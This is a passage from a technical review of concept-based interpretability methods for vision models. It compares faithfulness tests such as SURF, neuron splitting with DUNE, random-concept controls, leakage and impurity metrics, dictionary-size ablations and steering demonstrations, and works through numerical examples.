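| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ICE's surrogate gives random importances a perfect score because it never uses the importances. It rebuilds the activations along the correct direction, and the original last layer then applies the correct weight. The surrogate still detects random directions, so it is a reasonable test of the directions alone.

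With ConceptSHAP's surrogate, the random explanation has a lower probability error than the exact one but a higher logit error (168 versus 2). Which explanation scores better with this surrogate therefore depends entirely on the distance used.

Of the three measures, only SURF passes the check, but the check favours it. The exact explanation has the form that SURF assumes, so its error under SURF has to be zero. SURF could also give random directions a perfect score if a method used enough of them and fitted their importances. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, and any 2,048 independent directions can express every class's weights exactly. The check doesn't cover this case because it never combines random directions with fitted importances.

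### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concept directions with a method related to PCA. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that starts from segmented images. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of all the classes matches the network's. The last two rows are controls from the randomisation check, which used one concept per class instead of five.

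| Explanation | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Exact directions, random importances | 0.862 | 2.70 | 97.5% | 0.13 |
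| Random directions and importances | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Five of the seven methods keep the network's top class for more than 90% of images, but even the best puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same probability error as a completely random explanation used as a control, and CDISCO has a higher one. These three methods and ICE also have a larger logit error than the random explanation.

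The controls also suggest that part of the error for ICE and CRAFT may come from their importances rather than their directions. Both methods have a high share of correct top classes but a large probability error and a rank correlation near zero, and so does an explanation with perfect directions and random importances. SURF uses the importances as multipliers, although they weren't designed for this. ICE's measure how consistently a concept raises the class score, and CRAFT's measure how much of the output's variation a concept accounts for. For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importances that suit the surrogate. Fitting every method's importances in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the directions.

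Another explanation, from Kumar and Ahuja, is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. SURF then uses the concepts for "rabbit" to score photographs of violins, even though those concepts were fitted only to images of rabbits. The SAE avoids this problem because all classes share its 505 features, five of which are active at a time.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the explanation is for. CRAFT's concepts for rabbits may be enough to show which parts of a rabbit matter. To explain why the network chose "rabbit" over "hare", a method also needs to get the score for "hare" right.

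The SAE's performance varied by network. On VGG11, an older network, its probability error was 0.567, still the lowest of any method, but it kept the top class for only 62% of images, compared with 94% for ICE. On a network that estimates people's ages, its surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, which is less than the network's own average error of 5.14 years.

SURF works only for the final layer. The rest of the network after an earlier layer is non-linear, so a linear surrogate could fail there even if the concepts were exactly those the network uses. This is a serious restriction because most of the computation happens before the final layer. A SURF error of zero shows that the explanation correctly describes how the network turns its last activations into class scores, but not how it produced those activations.

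A perfect score also doesn't make an explanation useful. The exact explanation in the randomisation check has one concept per class, so its reason for a prediction of "dog" is that the activations point in the direction for dogs. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate test of interpretability.

### Deletion tests with a random control

For earlier layers, researchers still need tests that change the activations and observe the output. Comparing the results with random deletions of the same size can address part of the objection to unnatural inputs. If deleting a concept lowers accuracy only because the activations become strange, the random deletions should lower it by a similar amount. The difference between the two drops is better evidence of faithfulness than the drop from deleting the concept alone.

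Shi and colleagues show how much such a control can matter, although they strengthened concepts instead of deleting them. Their bottleneck model scores both an image and each class name on every concept, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. For each test image, they raised the scores of the concepts labeled as present. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that the edits affected the same number of concepts per image, but usually the wrong ones.

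| Images | Accuracy before | Correct concepts raised | Shuffled concepts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 87.1% | 81.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.5% | 83.2% | 53.5% |

The gain disappears when the concepts are wrong, so it doesn't come just from raising some scores. The control, an arbitrary edit, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on ImageNet but by 23 points on birds. A 20-point drop after deleting a few "important" concepts from the bird model would therefore not be strong evidence of faithfulness, because an arbitrary edit can do as much harm.

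The labels may have made the correct edits look better than they should. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images with an object detector that searched each image only for concepts listed for its true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the correct edits gave the model information about the true class, and shuffling the labels removed that information. The experiment would then show that the concept scores point to the right classes, but not that each score has the meaning its name suggests.

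A similar control for FACE would delete its concepts in random order as well as in order of importance. If random order did nearly as much damage, the importance scores would have added little. To test the concept directions, researchers could delete random directions instead. They would need to change the activations by the same amount in both cases, because an important concept usually accounts for a large part of the activations. Neither control solves the problem of incomplete deletion, such as the dog-shaped grey patch.

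### Splitting a neuron without any error

*DUNE* splits each neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original, so it needs no approximation. The split resembles the one Hesse and colleagues made to the channel for clocks and cauliflower, but it requires no labels and leaves no extra channel to cancel duplicated connections. Like Dreyer and colleagues, *DUNE* takes the images that most activate a neuron and clusters them by what each input from the layer below contributed, but its clustering algorithm sets the number of clusters.

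The method turns each cluster into a subunit and divides each of the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. If an input typically contributes much more to some clusters than to the rest, the method splits its weight equally among those clusters' subunits. Otherwise, it splits the weight among all the subunits.

A margin ρ between 0 and 1 determines what counts as "much more". The method looks for the smallest group of top-scoring clusters whose lowest contribution, multiplied by ρ, still exceeds the highest contribution outside the group. Suppose the neuron for dogs, violins and oceans has four inputs that respond to recognisable patterns, and ρ is 0.5:

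| Input | Typical contributions (dog, violin, ocean) | Original weight | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Ocean subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished wood | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Long lines | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brightness | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For long lines, the ocean cluster has the highest contribution, 0.6, but it fails the test alone because half of that is less than the violin cluster's 0.5. The two clusters pass together because half of 0.5 exceeds the next-highest contribution, 0.1, so they share the weight.

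If a photograph of a dog activates the four inputs at 1, 0, 0.2 and 1, the original neuron receives 2.0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 3.1. The subunits receive 2.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which also add up to 3.1. The totals match for any image, because the divided weights sum to the original ones. The method adds the subunits before the rest of the network runs, so every prediction stays the same.

### The comparison on DINOv2

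*DUNE* compares the method with eleven alternatives, including the original neurons, on the final layer of DINOv2. The SAEs and most of the other decompositions have about eight times as many features as the layer has neurons. The table shows nine of the twelve methods, with two of the automatic scores, the C-Score and the simulation score, as percentages. The judges' column shows how often three vision-language models preferred a method's top images to another method's. The last two columns measure faithfulness by the network's accuracy on the reconstructed activations and the share of the original activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.

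| Method | C-Score | Simulation score | Judges' preference | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% | 100% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| SemiNMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47% | 82.2% | 88.6% |
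| PCA | 33.0 | 14.5 | 54% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| ReLU SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35% | 77.6% | 47.8% |

The JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs both have lower C-Scores than the original neurons. The JumpReLU SAE reproduces the layer almost perfectly, so a faithful decomposition can have less coherent features than the neurons. The ReLU SAE also reproduces the layer poorly, but this and its low C-Score may be due to a problem with its training on DINOv2. On another transformer, trained on class labels, the same design had a C-Score of 54.6, against 36.4 for the neurons. Separate training runs of either SAE on DINOv2 also produced very different directions, with an average similarity of 13%.

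The methods rank differently on the three scores. Of the twelve methods, SemiNMF ranks first with the judges, fifth on the C-Score and seventh on the simulation score. The judges prefer PCA's directions to the original neurons, but the neurons have the better C-Score. Some disagreement is understandable, since the judges see only a few top images per feature, while the simulation score covers a whole test set. DUNE ranks first or second on all three, which makes its advantage over the neurons more credible than any single score would.

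The accuracy column can also make a decomposition look more faithful than it is. SemiNMF loses over 40% of the variance but only six percentage points of accuracy. As with the surrogates, the top class often stays the same despite large changes elsewhere in the output.

### Why an exact sum does not give the parts a meaning

The same total can be split among subunits in infinitely many ways. In the example, the subunits received 2.3, 0.4 and 0.4. If each subunit took a third of every weight instead, each would receive about 1.03, and the total would still be 3.1. Each subunit would be a scaled-down copy of the original neuron, polysemantic in the same way. Any split that preserves the total gets perfect scores for accuracy and explained variance, so these scores provide no evidence about the individual subunits.

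*DUNE* includes two exact decompositions that confirm this. One divides each neuron's weights among random groups, and the other is PCA with as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

| Exact decomposition | C-Score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| PCA with all directions | 23.4 | 9.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

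The random-division control shows that DUNE's higher scores come from the clusters, not simply from having more units. But the network does not necessarily represent groups of similar images as separate concepts.

*DUNE* also tested a variant that clustered the layer's activations directly with k-means and used the cluster centres as concept directions. Its C-Score was 78.6, well above DUNE's 64.9, because the C-Score measures similarity in the space where the clustering took place. But the judges ranked this variant below the random division of weights.

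Later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so they can't distinguish a contribution of 2.3 from the dog subunit from the same contribution from the violin subunit. The subunits do describe real, different routes by which inputs reach the neuron, because their weights come from the network itself. To support the separate claim that a route corresponds to a single concept, researchers have to change one subunit and check what happens to the output, as *DUNE* also does in an experiment with image captions.

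## What changing the number of concepts reveals

Researchers choose the number of concepts in a decomposition, either directly or through another setting. In an ablation, they vary this number and measure accuracy, faithfulness and interpretability. If a method recovers the network's own concepts, all three should improve until the decomposition has enough concepts, then level off. But some measures keep improving as concepts are added, even when the concepts are meaningless.

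Researchers can change the number of concepts by refitting the decomposition at each size or by deleting concepts from one they have already fitted. For PCA the two are equivalent, because its first five directions are the same whether we fit five or fifty. Refitting NMF or an SAE at a different size can change every concept. For example, NMF might describe dog photographs as "dog" and "grass" with two concepts, and as "head", "body" and "grass" with three. Researchers can therefore refit to find out what a method can do at each size, or delete concepts to find out how much a particular decomposition depends on them.

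### Why random directions can match the network's accuracy

Suppose the activation vector h has n numbers and the network's last layer computes the class scores Fh + b. We draw m random directions and stack them as the rows of a matrix R, so the concept scores are s = Rh. If m is at least n, the directions almost certainly span all n dimensions, and the matrix RᵀR has an inverse. We can then give a new classifier the weights

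W = F(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ

and its output is

Ws + b = F(RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀRh + b = Fh + b

The new classifier agrees with the network on every image, although its concepts are random.

In the two-neuron example, the weights for "dog" were (3, 4). Suppose we pick the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3) and name them "teapot" and "thunder". An image of a lone dog, with activations of (0.6, 0.8), scores 2 for teapot and 3 for thunder. These add up to 5, which is the network's dog score. The sum equals the dog score for every other image too, because (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4). The explanation "dog, because of teapot and thunder" is therefore useless even though it always gives the network's exact score.

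With fewer directions than dimensions, the scores no longer determine the activations. But random projections roughly preserve the distances between images, so a classifier can still do well if the classes are far apart.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that concepts are named correctly when they were chosen to cover the space of image vectors. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) selects concepts one at a time to rebuild CLIP's image vectors as closely as possible, stopping at a set number or when every remaining candidate is a combination of those already selected. Its bottleneck model averaged 87.0% accuracy on eleven data sets, against 87.4% for a classifier trained directly on the vectors. Covering the space doesn't guarantee this result, because the model describes each image with only a few concepts. The small gap shows that the concepts preserved most of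 the useful information, but checking their names requires a separate test.

### Random concepts in flat and tree-shaped bottlenecks

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, measured how accurately models can classify images using meaningless concepts. They made phrases from one to five random dictionary words and used CLIP to score every image for every phrase. A flat bottleneck model passes all the scores to one linear classifier. Their model arranges the classes in a tree, which might first separate animals from vehicles and then divide the animals further. Each branching point uses its own subset of the concepts, and the probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path.

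These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The tree has four branching points.

| Random concepts in total | Accuracy of flat model | Accuracy of tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

A classifier trained directly on CLIP's 512-number vectors reached 94.6%, and the flat model came within five points of that with 64 meaningless phrases. With 512 phrases, weights that close the gap should exist, but training did not find them. One likely reason is that CLIP gives random phrases similar vectors, which would make the required weights very large.

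The tree's classifiers can exploit meaningless scores as well as the flat model can, although Wang and Paschke conclude that the tree resists leakage. Each classifier normally has fewer scores to exploit, because each of the tree's decisions uses only about a quarter of the concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the two models were about equally accurate. With 16 phrases, for example, the tree scored 76.0% and the flat model 76.9%.

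To measure how much the meaning of the concepts matters, Wang and Paschke calculate the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random phrases with concepts proposed by a language model. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, the gain was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for a flat model. Most of this difference comes from the tree's lower accuracy with random phrases, since the two models were almost equally accurate with meaningful concepts (91.6% and 90.9%).

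The gain also includes the benefit of selection. Wang and Paschke used the class labels to pick the most useful meaningful concepts from a large pool, but apparently drew the random phrases without any such selection. In a separate experiment, they picked meaningful concepts at random, which lets us roughly separate the two effects in the tree:

| Concepts in the tree | CIFAR-10 | Human actions | Birds |
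|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 76.5% | 72.8% | 47.1% |
| Meaningful concepts, picked at random | 81.3% | 81.8% | 57.5% |
| Meaningful concepts, picked using the labels | 92.3% | 85.4% | 65.8% |

On CIFAR-10, meaning adds about 5 points and selection about 11, but for human actions and birds, meaning adds more than selection. The two experiments may have used slightly different settings, so these figures are approximate. A fairer control would apply the same selection procedure to the pool of random phrases.

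### Counting the concepts behind each prediction

A model with many concepts can still base each prediction on a few of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng therefore proposed in 2024 reporting the number of effective concepts, which Wang and Paschke describe as the average number of concepts used to predict each class. For a linear classifier, this means counting the weights that are not close to zero. Researchers can add a penalty that shrinks most weights, then compare models that have the same number of effective concepts.

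Wang and Paschke varied the number of effective concepts on CIFAR-10, using meaningful concepts. Without a penalty, the flat model used 57 effective concepts and reached 91.4% accuracy, while the tree used 7 and reached 91.7%. With five effective concepts each, the flat model fell to 85.9% and the tree only to 90.7%. This is better evidence for the tree than its low score with random phrases, because it compares the two models' accuracy under the same limit.

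The limit may also help distinguish meaningful concepts from random ones. The flat model needed a penalty of 0.8 to reach five effective concepts. In another experiment, a flat model with 60 random phrases and a nominal penalty of 0.8 scored only 37%. The gap in scores between meaningful and random concepts grew from about 2 points without a penalty to almost 50 with one. This comparison is rough, because the two penalties differed slightly in form and the random model may have kept fewer than five concepts.

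The number of effective concepts doesn't limit what information each concept score contains. A score between 0 and 1 can vary in the third decimal place, and a classifier can use that variation to get information unrelated to the concept's name.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concept scores carry about the class beyond what the true concepts already provide. If y is the class, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores, leakage is

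I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the class. Suppose two species have the same listed attributes and are equally common, so the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the predicted scores let us identify the species with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain and the leakage is 0.53 bits. The scores must contain something that isn't on the list, such as the background.

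Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two uncertainties by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the predicted scores. On artificial data, the estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The researchers suggest that a narrow bottleneck increases the potential for leakage. However, changing the number of concepts also changed how they generated the classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of concepts. Some estimates were negative, which true leakage can't be, so small values are unreliable.

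This definition can also give zero leakage when the predicted scores have nothing to do with the concepts they are named after. This happens if the true concepts fully determine the class, because H(y | c) is then zero. Bird photographs come close to this case because researchers usually give every bird of a species the same attributes.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, instead measure leakage in growing subsets of the concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each ℓ, they predict the class from the first ℓ true concepts and from the first ℓ predicted scores. If gap(ℓ) is the amount by which the predicted scores do better, measured by F1, then

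LEAK = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average F1 of the true concepts)

Suppose there are three concepts. The true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as the subset grows, and the predicted scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The first two gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, and the third counts as zero because it is negative, so the average gap is 0.167. Dividing by 1 − 0.667, where 0.667 is the average F1 score for the true labels, gives a LEAK of 0.5.

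Debole and colleagues compared a standard bottleneck model, trained on human labels, with models that learn their concepts from vision-language models. On CelebA, the models had to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 attributes.

| Images | Model | Class F1 | Concept accuracy | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
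| Birds | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Debole and colleagues describe concept accuracy as an area under the ROC curve. Random guessing gives 0.5 on that scale, so values of 0.25 and 0.32 are surprisingly low and are best used only to compare models.

On CelebA, VLG-CBM's concepts are much less accurate than the standard model's, but it predicts the class better, and its LEAK is high. On birds, the label-free model also predicts the class well despite inaccurate concepts, but its LEAK is almost zero. The blind spot may explain this, because the true attributes identify a species so well that the predicted scores can hardly do better.

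Debole and colleagues gave every model the same fixed list of concepts, 112 for birds. The three models that relied on vision-language models did worse with the fixed list than in their original publications, which used up to ten thousand concepts proposed by language models. Debole and colleagues suspect that the longer lists helped by preserving more information about the class, whether or not the concepts meant anything.

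### Training on shuffled concept labels

A direct test for leakage is to make the concept labels meaningless and see whether the model can still predict the class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this by giving each training image another image's concept labels while keeping its own class label. The concepts are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they no longer describe the images. After retraining, a model whose predictions depend on what the concepts mean should do no better than chance.

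CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so chance accuracy is 1%. Two models that pass only binary concepts to the classifier scored 1.0%, and a third, which models the correlations between concepts, scored 5.0%. The label-free model, which learns 892 continuous concept scores from CLIP, scored 65.3%. It had reached 64.8% with the correct concept scores, so its accuracy was no evidence that its concepts were correct.

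The algebra for random directions suggests that this is because 892 arbitrary continuous scores can preserve nearly everything in CLIP's image vectors, which often have only 512 or 768 numbers.

The test required turning off a filter that normally removes concepts the model has learned poorly. With shuffled labels, the filter would have removed every concept, so the normal version of the model would have failed visibly. The result shows how much class information the bottleneck can carry without meaningful concepts, but not how much of the normal model's accuracy comes from leakage.

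A second test replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones. If the classifier relies on the concepts' meaning, accuracy should rise. Correcting 50 randomly chosen concepts raised the accuracy of a model with binary concepts from 62.0% to 64.0%, but lowered that of the label-free model from 64.8% to 61.2%.

### Impurity scores and halved concept sets

Concept scores can also contain information about one another. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, measure this with the oracle impurity score. For every pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict the true label of j from the learned score for i. They record how well it ranks images with the concept above images without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then repeat this with the true label of i as the input. If π̂ᵢⱼ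 and πᵢⱼ are the two results and there are k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) √(Σᵢⱼ (π̂ᵢⱼ − πᵢⱼ)²)

Suppose striped bellies and red crowns occur independently. If the learned score for "striped belly" predicts red crowns with a result of 0.9, where the true label gives 0.5, and everything else matches, the impurity score is (2/2) × 0.4 = 0.4. Comparing with true labels avoids penalising a model for correlations that really exist, such as black crowns occurring with black throats. But the impurity score also rises when a model predicts a concept badly, so it doesn't measure impurity alone.

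The niche impurity score measures whether information about a concept is spread over several other scores, none of which reveals much alone. For each concept, it excludes the scores whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold and tests how well the remaining scores predict the concept. It then averages the results over all concepts and a range of thresholds. When the true concepts are correlated, niche impurity can exceed 0.5 even for perfectly clean concept scores, so its values are hard to interpret without a baseline.

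To check both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed clean and contaminated versions of five correlated concepts. In the clean version, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one a random value between 0 and 0.05. In the contaminated version, they divide each range into 16 intervals, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A value of 0.97 falls in interval 6, counting from 0. In binary, 6 is 0110, so the second and third of the other concepts are present and the first and fourth are absent.

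| Score | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The older disentanglement scores barely changed. The Eastwood and Williams score bases each prediction on all the features at once. The score for "red crown" already predicts red crowns perfectly, so using the copy hidden in "striped belly" would not improve the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the mutual information gap fails because mutual information is hard to estimate. For example, an estimate that sorts the scores into coarse bins would miss intervals only 0.003 wide.

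In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used both impurity scores to study the effect of missing concepts. They tested several bottleneck models on bird images with all the concepts, with a random half removed, and with the half that best predicts the species removed. They also tested a training penalty that limits how much information about the image the concept scores retain. The table shows oracle impurity for two of the models. One of them, IntCEM, is a concept embedding model trained to make good use of corrections.

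| Model | All concepts | Random half removed | Most predictive half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concepts | 4.3% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Binary concepts, with penalty | 2.6% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| IntCEM | 8.7% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| IntCEM, with penalty | 6.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% |

Impurity at least doubled in every case. Without the penalty, removing a random half of the concepts raised impurity by more than three quarters as much as removing the most predictive half. Most of the increase therefore comes from having fewer concepts rather than from losing the most predictive ones.

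If we deleted a random half of the concepts after training and left the remaining scores unchanged, the expected impurity would rise by a factor of at most about 1.4, because the impurity score is close to an average over pairs. The observed increase is larger than the formula alone can explain, which suggests that models trained with fewer concepts put more extra information into each one. For example, if "striped belly" is missing from the list but helps to identify a species, training rewards the model for encoding it in another concept's score.

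For the model with binary concepts, the penalty reduced impurity by about 40% but changed species accuracy only from 65.0% to 65.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would have revealed little of this change.

### What happens as an unsupervised dictionary grows

Bottleneck models with few concepts tend to encode more information in each concept than its name covers. Concepts in unsupervised decompositions have no fixed names to deviate from, and adding more of them causes different problems.

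Kumar and Ahuja varied the number of concepts in several methods and measured SURF, their test of whether an explanation reproduces the network's class scores. Several methods gained little from extra concepts or became less faithful, and only two improved steadily. A trained classifier can ignore a useless concept by giving it a weight of zero, but SURF uses the importances that each method supplies. Duplicate concepts are one possible reason why adding concepts can reduce faithfulness. If a small decomposition has one dog direction with an importance of 5, and a larger one has two nearly identical dog directions, each with an importance of 5, an image of a lone dog scores about 10 with the larger one instead of 5.

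Klotz and colleagues varied the dictionary size of their SAEs. Larger dictionaries often matched human labels better but responded less reliably when an editor changed the labelled attribute in a photograph. Some types of SAE did not follow this pattern.

Feature splitting could produce this pattern. When a dictionary grows, several narrower features may replace one broad feature, such as features for spaniels and terriers in place of one for dogs. Splitting differs from absorption, where the dog feature remains but fails to fire for spaniels. If a spaniel's activations consist of a dog direction plus a detail of length 0.3, a dog feature alone leaves a squared error of 0.09. A spaniel feature can leave no error, also with only one active feature. Splitting therefore lowers the training loss as long as there are unused features and details left to capture.

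Splitting affects the usual scores in different ways. Suppose there are ten equally common breeds, and photographs have a similarity of 0.8 within a breed and 0.5 between breeds:

| Measure | One dog feature | Ten breed features |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of a feature's images | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Best single feature's F1 for "dog" | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| F1 for "dog" with all ten features grouped | – | 1.00 |

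The images look more coherent after the split, but the features don't separate dogs from other things any better. The match with the label may get worse, depending on whether the researchers allow groups of features.

Splitting by species could explain why a better match can accompany a weaker response. Features for individual striped species can together match "striped belly" well, but they might all fail to fire when an editor paints stripes on another species. Confirming this would require examining the individual features.

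Splitting a concept into narrower ones can be useful. A biologist may want a concept for each dog breed, while a casual user may want only "dog", and the network may represent both levels. The choice of dictionary size matters less with a Matryoshka SAE, because its nested groups of concepts serve as dictionaries of several sizes.

### How many clusters, and how many concepts a person can use

Methods that split a single neuron also require choosing the number of parts. With two clusters, the neuron for dogs, violins and oceans still has one mixed part, while with three, the parts can match the concepts. With four, the dogs might divide into spaniels and terriers. If there are 100 top images, 100 clusters would make every part perfectly coherent, because each would contain one image. Faithfulness can't be used to choose the number, because an exact split such as *DUNE*'s reproduces the neuron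 with any number of parts.

A common solution is the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose a dog photograph has an average distance of 0.4 from the other dogs and 1.0 from the violins, so it scores 0.6. If researchers then split the dogs into two clusters by breed, its average distance might be 0.3 from its own breed and 0.5 from the other, which lowers its score to 0.4. The score therefore favours three clusters over four, even though the clusters get tighter. It also depends on how the researchers measure distance. Some algorithms set the number of clusters automatically, but they usually have another setting, such as a minimum cluster size, that affects the number.

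Human working memory also limits how many concepts a single explanation can use, regardless of the dictionary's size. Psychologists' estimates of how many items people can hold in mind at once range from about four to seven. The 38 features active at a time in a 7,680-feature SAE far exceed this, so a developer would normally show only the strongest few. If all 38 contributed equally to a class score, any five would account for 13% of it.

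An ablation can measure how much accuracy a model loses when its explanations are shortened. Limiting each class to about five concepts lowered the accuracy of Wang and Paschke's flat model by 5.5 points. Reporting only the full model's accuracy would have hidden this loss, which matters because nobody could follow an explanation with 57 concepts.

### What a sound ablation reports

A sound ablation includes a random control at every size, built with the same procedure as the real decomposition. For a bottleneck model, the control could use shuffled concept labels, or random phrases selected from their pool in the same way as the meaningful concepts. For an SAE, it could be an untrained SAE with the same dictionary size and number of active features. For a split neuron, researchers could shuffle each input's contributions among the images and cluster the result. This control is useful because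 clusters get tighter as their number grows, even when the data have no real groups. Repeating each size with several random seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

It also reports more than one measure, including at least one that doesn't automatically improve as concepts are added. Accuracy, reconstruction and the similarity of a feature's images all tend to rise with the number of concepts. SURF, the response to edited images, and people's success at predicting what a feature responds to can all fall, though few studies have the resources to test people at every size.

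The number of concepts also matters when comparing meaningful concepts with random ones. On CIFAR-10, the flat model with 64 random phrases was within 5 points of the classifier trained on the full vectors, so meaningful concepts had little room to do better. With eight phrases, the gap was 31 points. Wang and Paschke compared meaningful and random concepts with 60 of each. Using eight or sixteen would have been a much stronger test of whether the concepts' meaning mattered.

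## Why a visible change in the output does not show disentanglement

In many papers on concept decompositions, researchers demonstrate a feature's effect by changing its activation and letting the rest of the model run. A generated face gains a fringe, a caption mentions pencils, or the predicted class changes. With an image generator, researchers may move a feature through a range of values and show the resulting pictures in a row, which they call a latent traversal. In other models, they usually call the procedure steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the researchers inserted an SAE after LLaVA's image encoder, showed the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased one feature's activation, the poem began to include attributes of a pencil and eventually mentioned only pencils.

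Edited photographs test what a feature responds to, whereas steering tests what it affects. The pencil poem shows that the feature affects the text, but disentanglement also requires everything else to stay the same, which demonstrations rarely measure.

### Why almost any direction has an effect

Let yₖ(h) be the strength of attribute k in the output that a model produces from activations h. If we move the activations a short distance α along a direction d of length 1, then

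yₖ(h + αd) ≈ yₖ(h) + α(gₖ·d)

where gₖ is the gradient, the direction in which the attribute rises fastest. The attribute stays the same only if d is perpendicular to gₖ, which a random direction almost never is. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/28 of the effect of the best direction. A researcher who moves 28 times as far can therefore expect a change of similar size, although the formula is only a rough guide over such a distance.

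A selective direction has to be perpendicular to the gradient of every attribute except its target. This is much harder, and superposition can make it impossible. In the two-neuron example, the directions for dog, violin and ocean are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). Suppose later layers compute each concept's strength by projecting the activations onto its direction. Moving by 1 along the dog direction then raises the dog's strength by 1 and the violin's by 0.6, and lowers the ocean's by 0.28. To leave the violin's strength unchanged, we would have to change only neuron B, but that would change the ocean's. No edit to these two neurons affects only the dog, even though we know the correct direction for every concept.

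### Other ways to be misled

A figure may show only the images where the edit worked. If an edit succeeds on a quarter of 200 images, the researchers have 50 successes to choose from. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows four hand-picked faces, but it also shows the sixteen randomly drawn faces they were picked from, including the failed attempts.

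Editing one attribute can also change other attributes that occur with it. In the CelebA photographs, blond hair often accompanies heavy makeup and the label "female". An edit along a blond-hair classifier's direction tends to change all three, but viewers who check only the hair would call it a success.

The part of the model that produces the output also fills in plausible detail. An image generator has learned what complete faces look like, so a vague change towards "glamorous" can produce specific lipstick and earrings. The output can also lose detail. In the study with the pencil poem, a feature for golden retrievers could trigger any dog-related output, perhaps because the language model did not distinguish between breeds.

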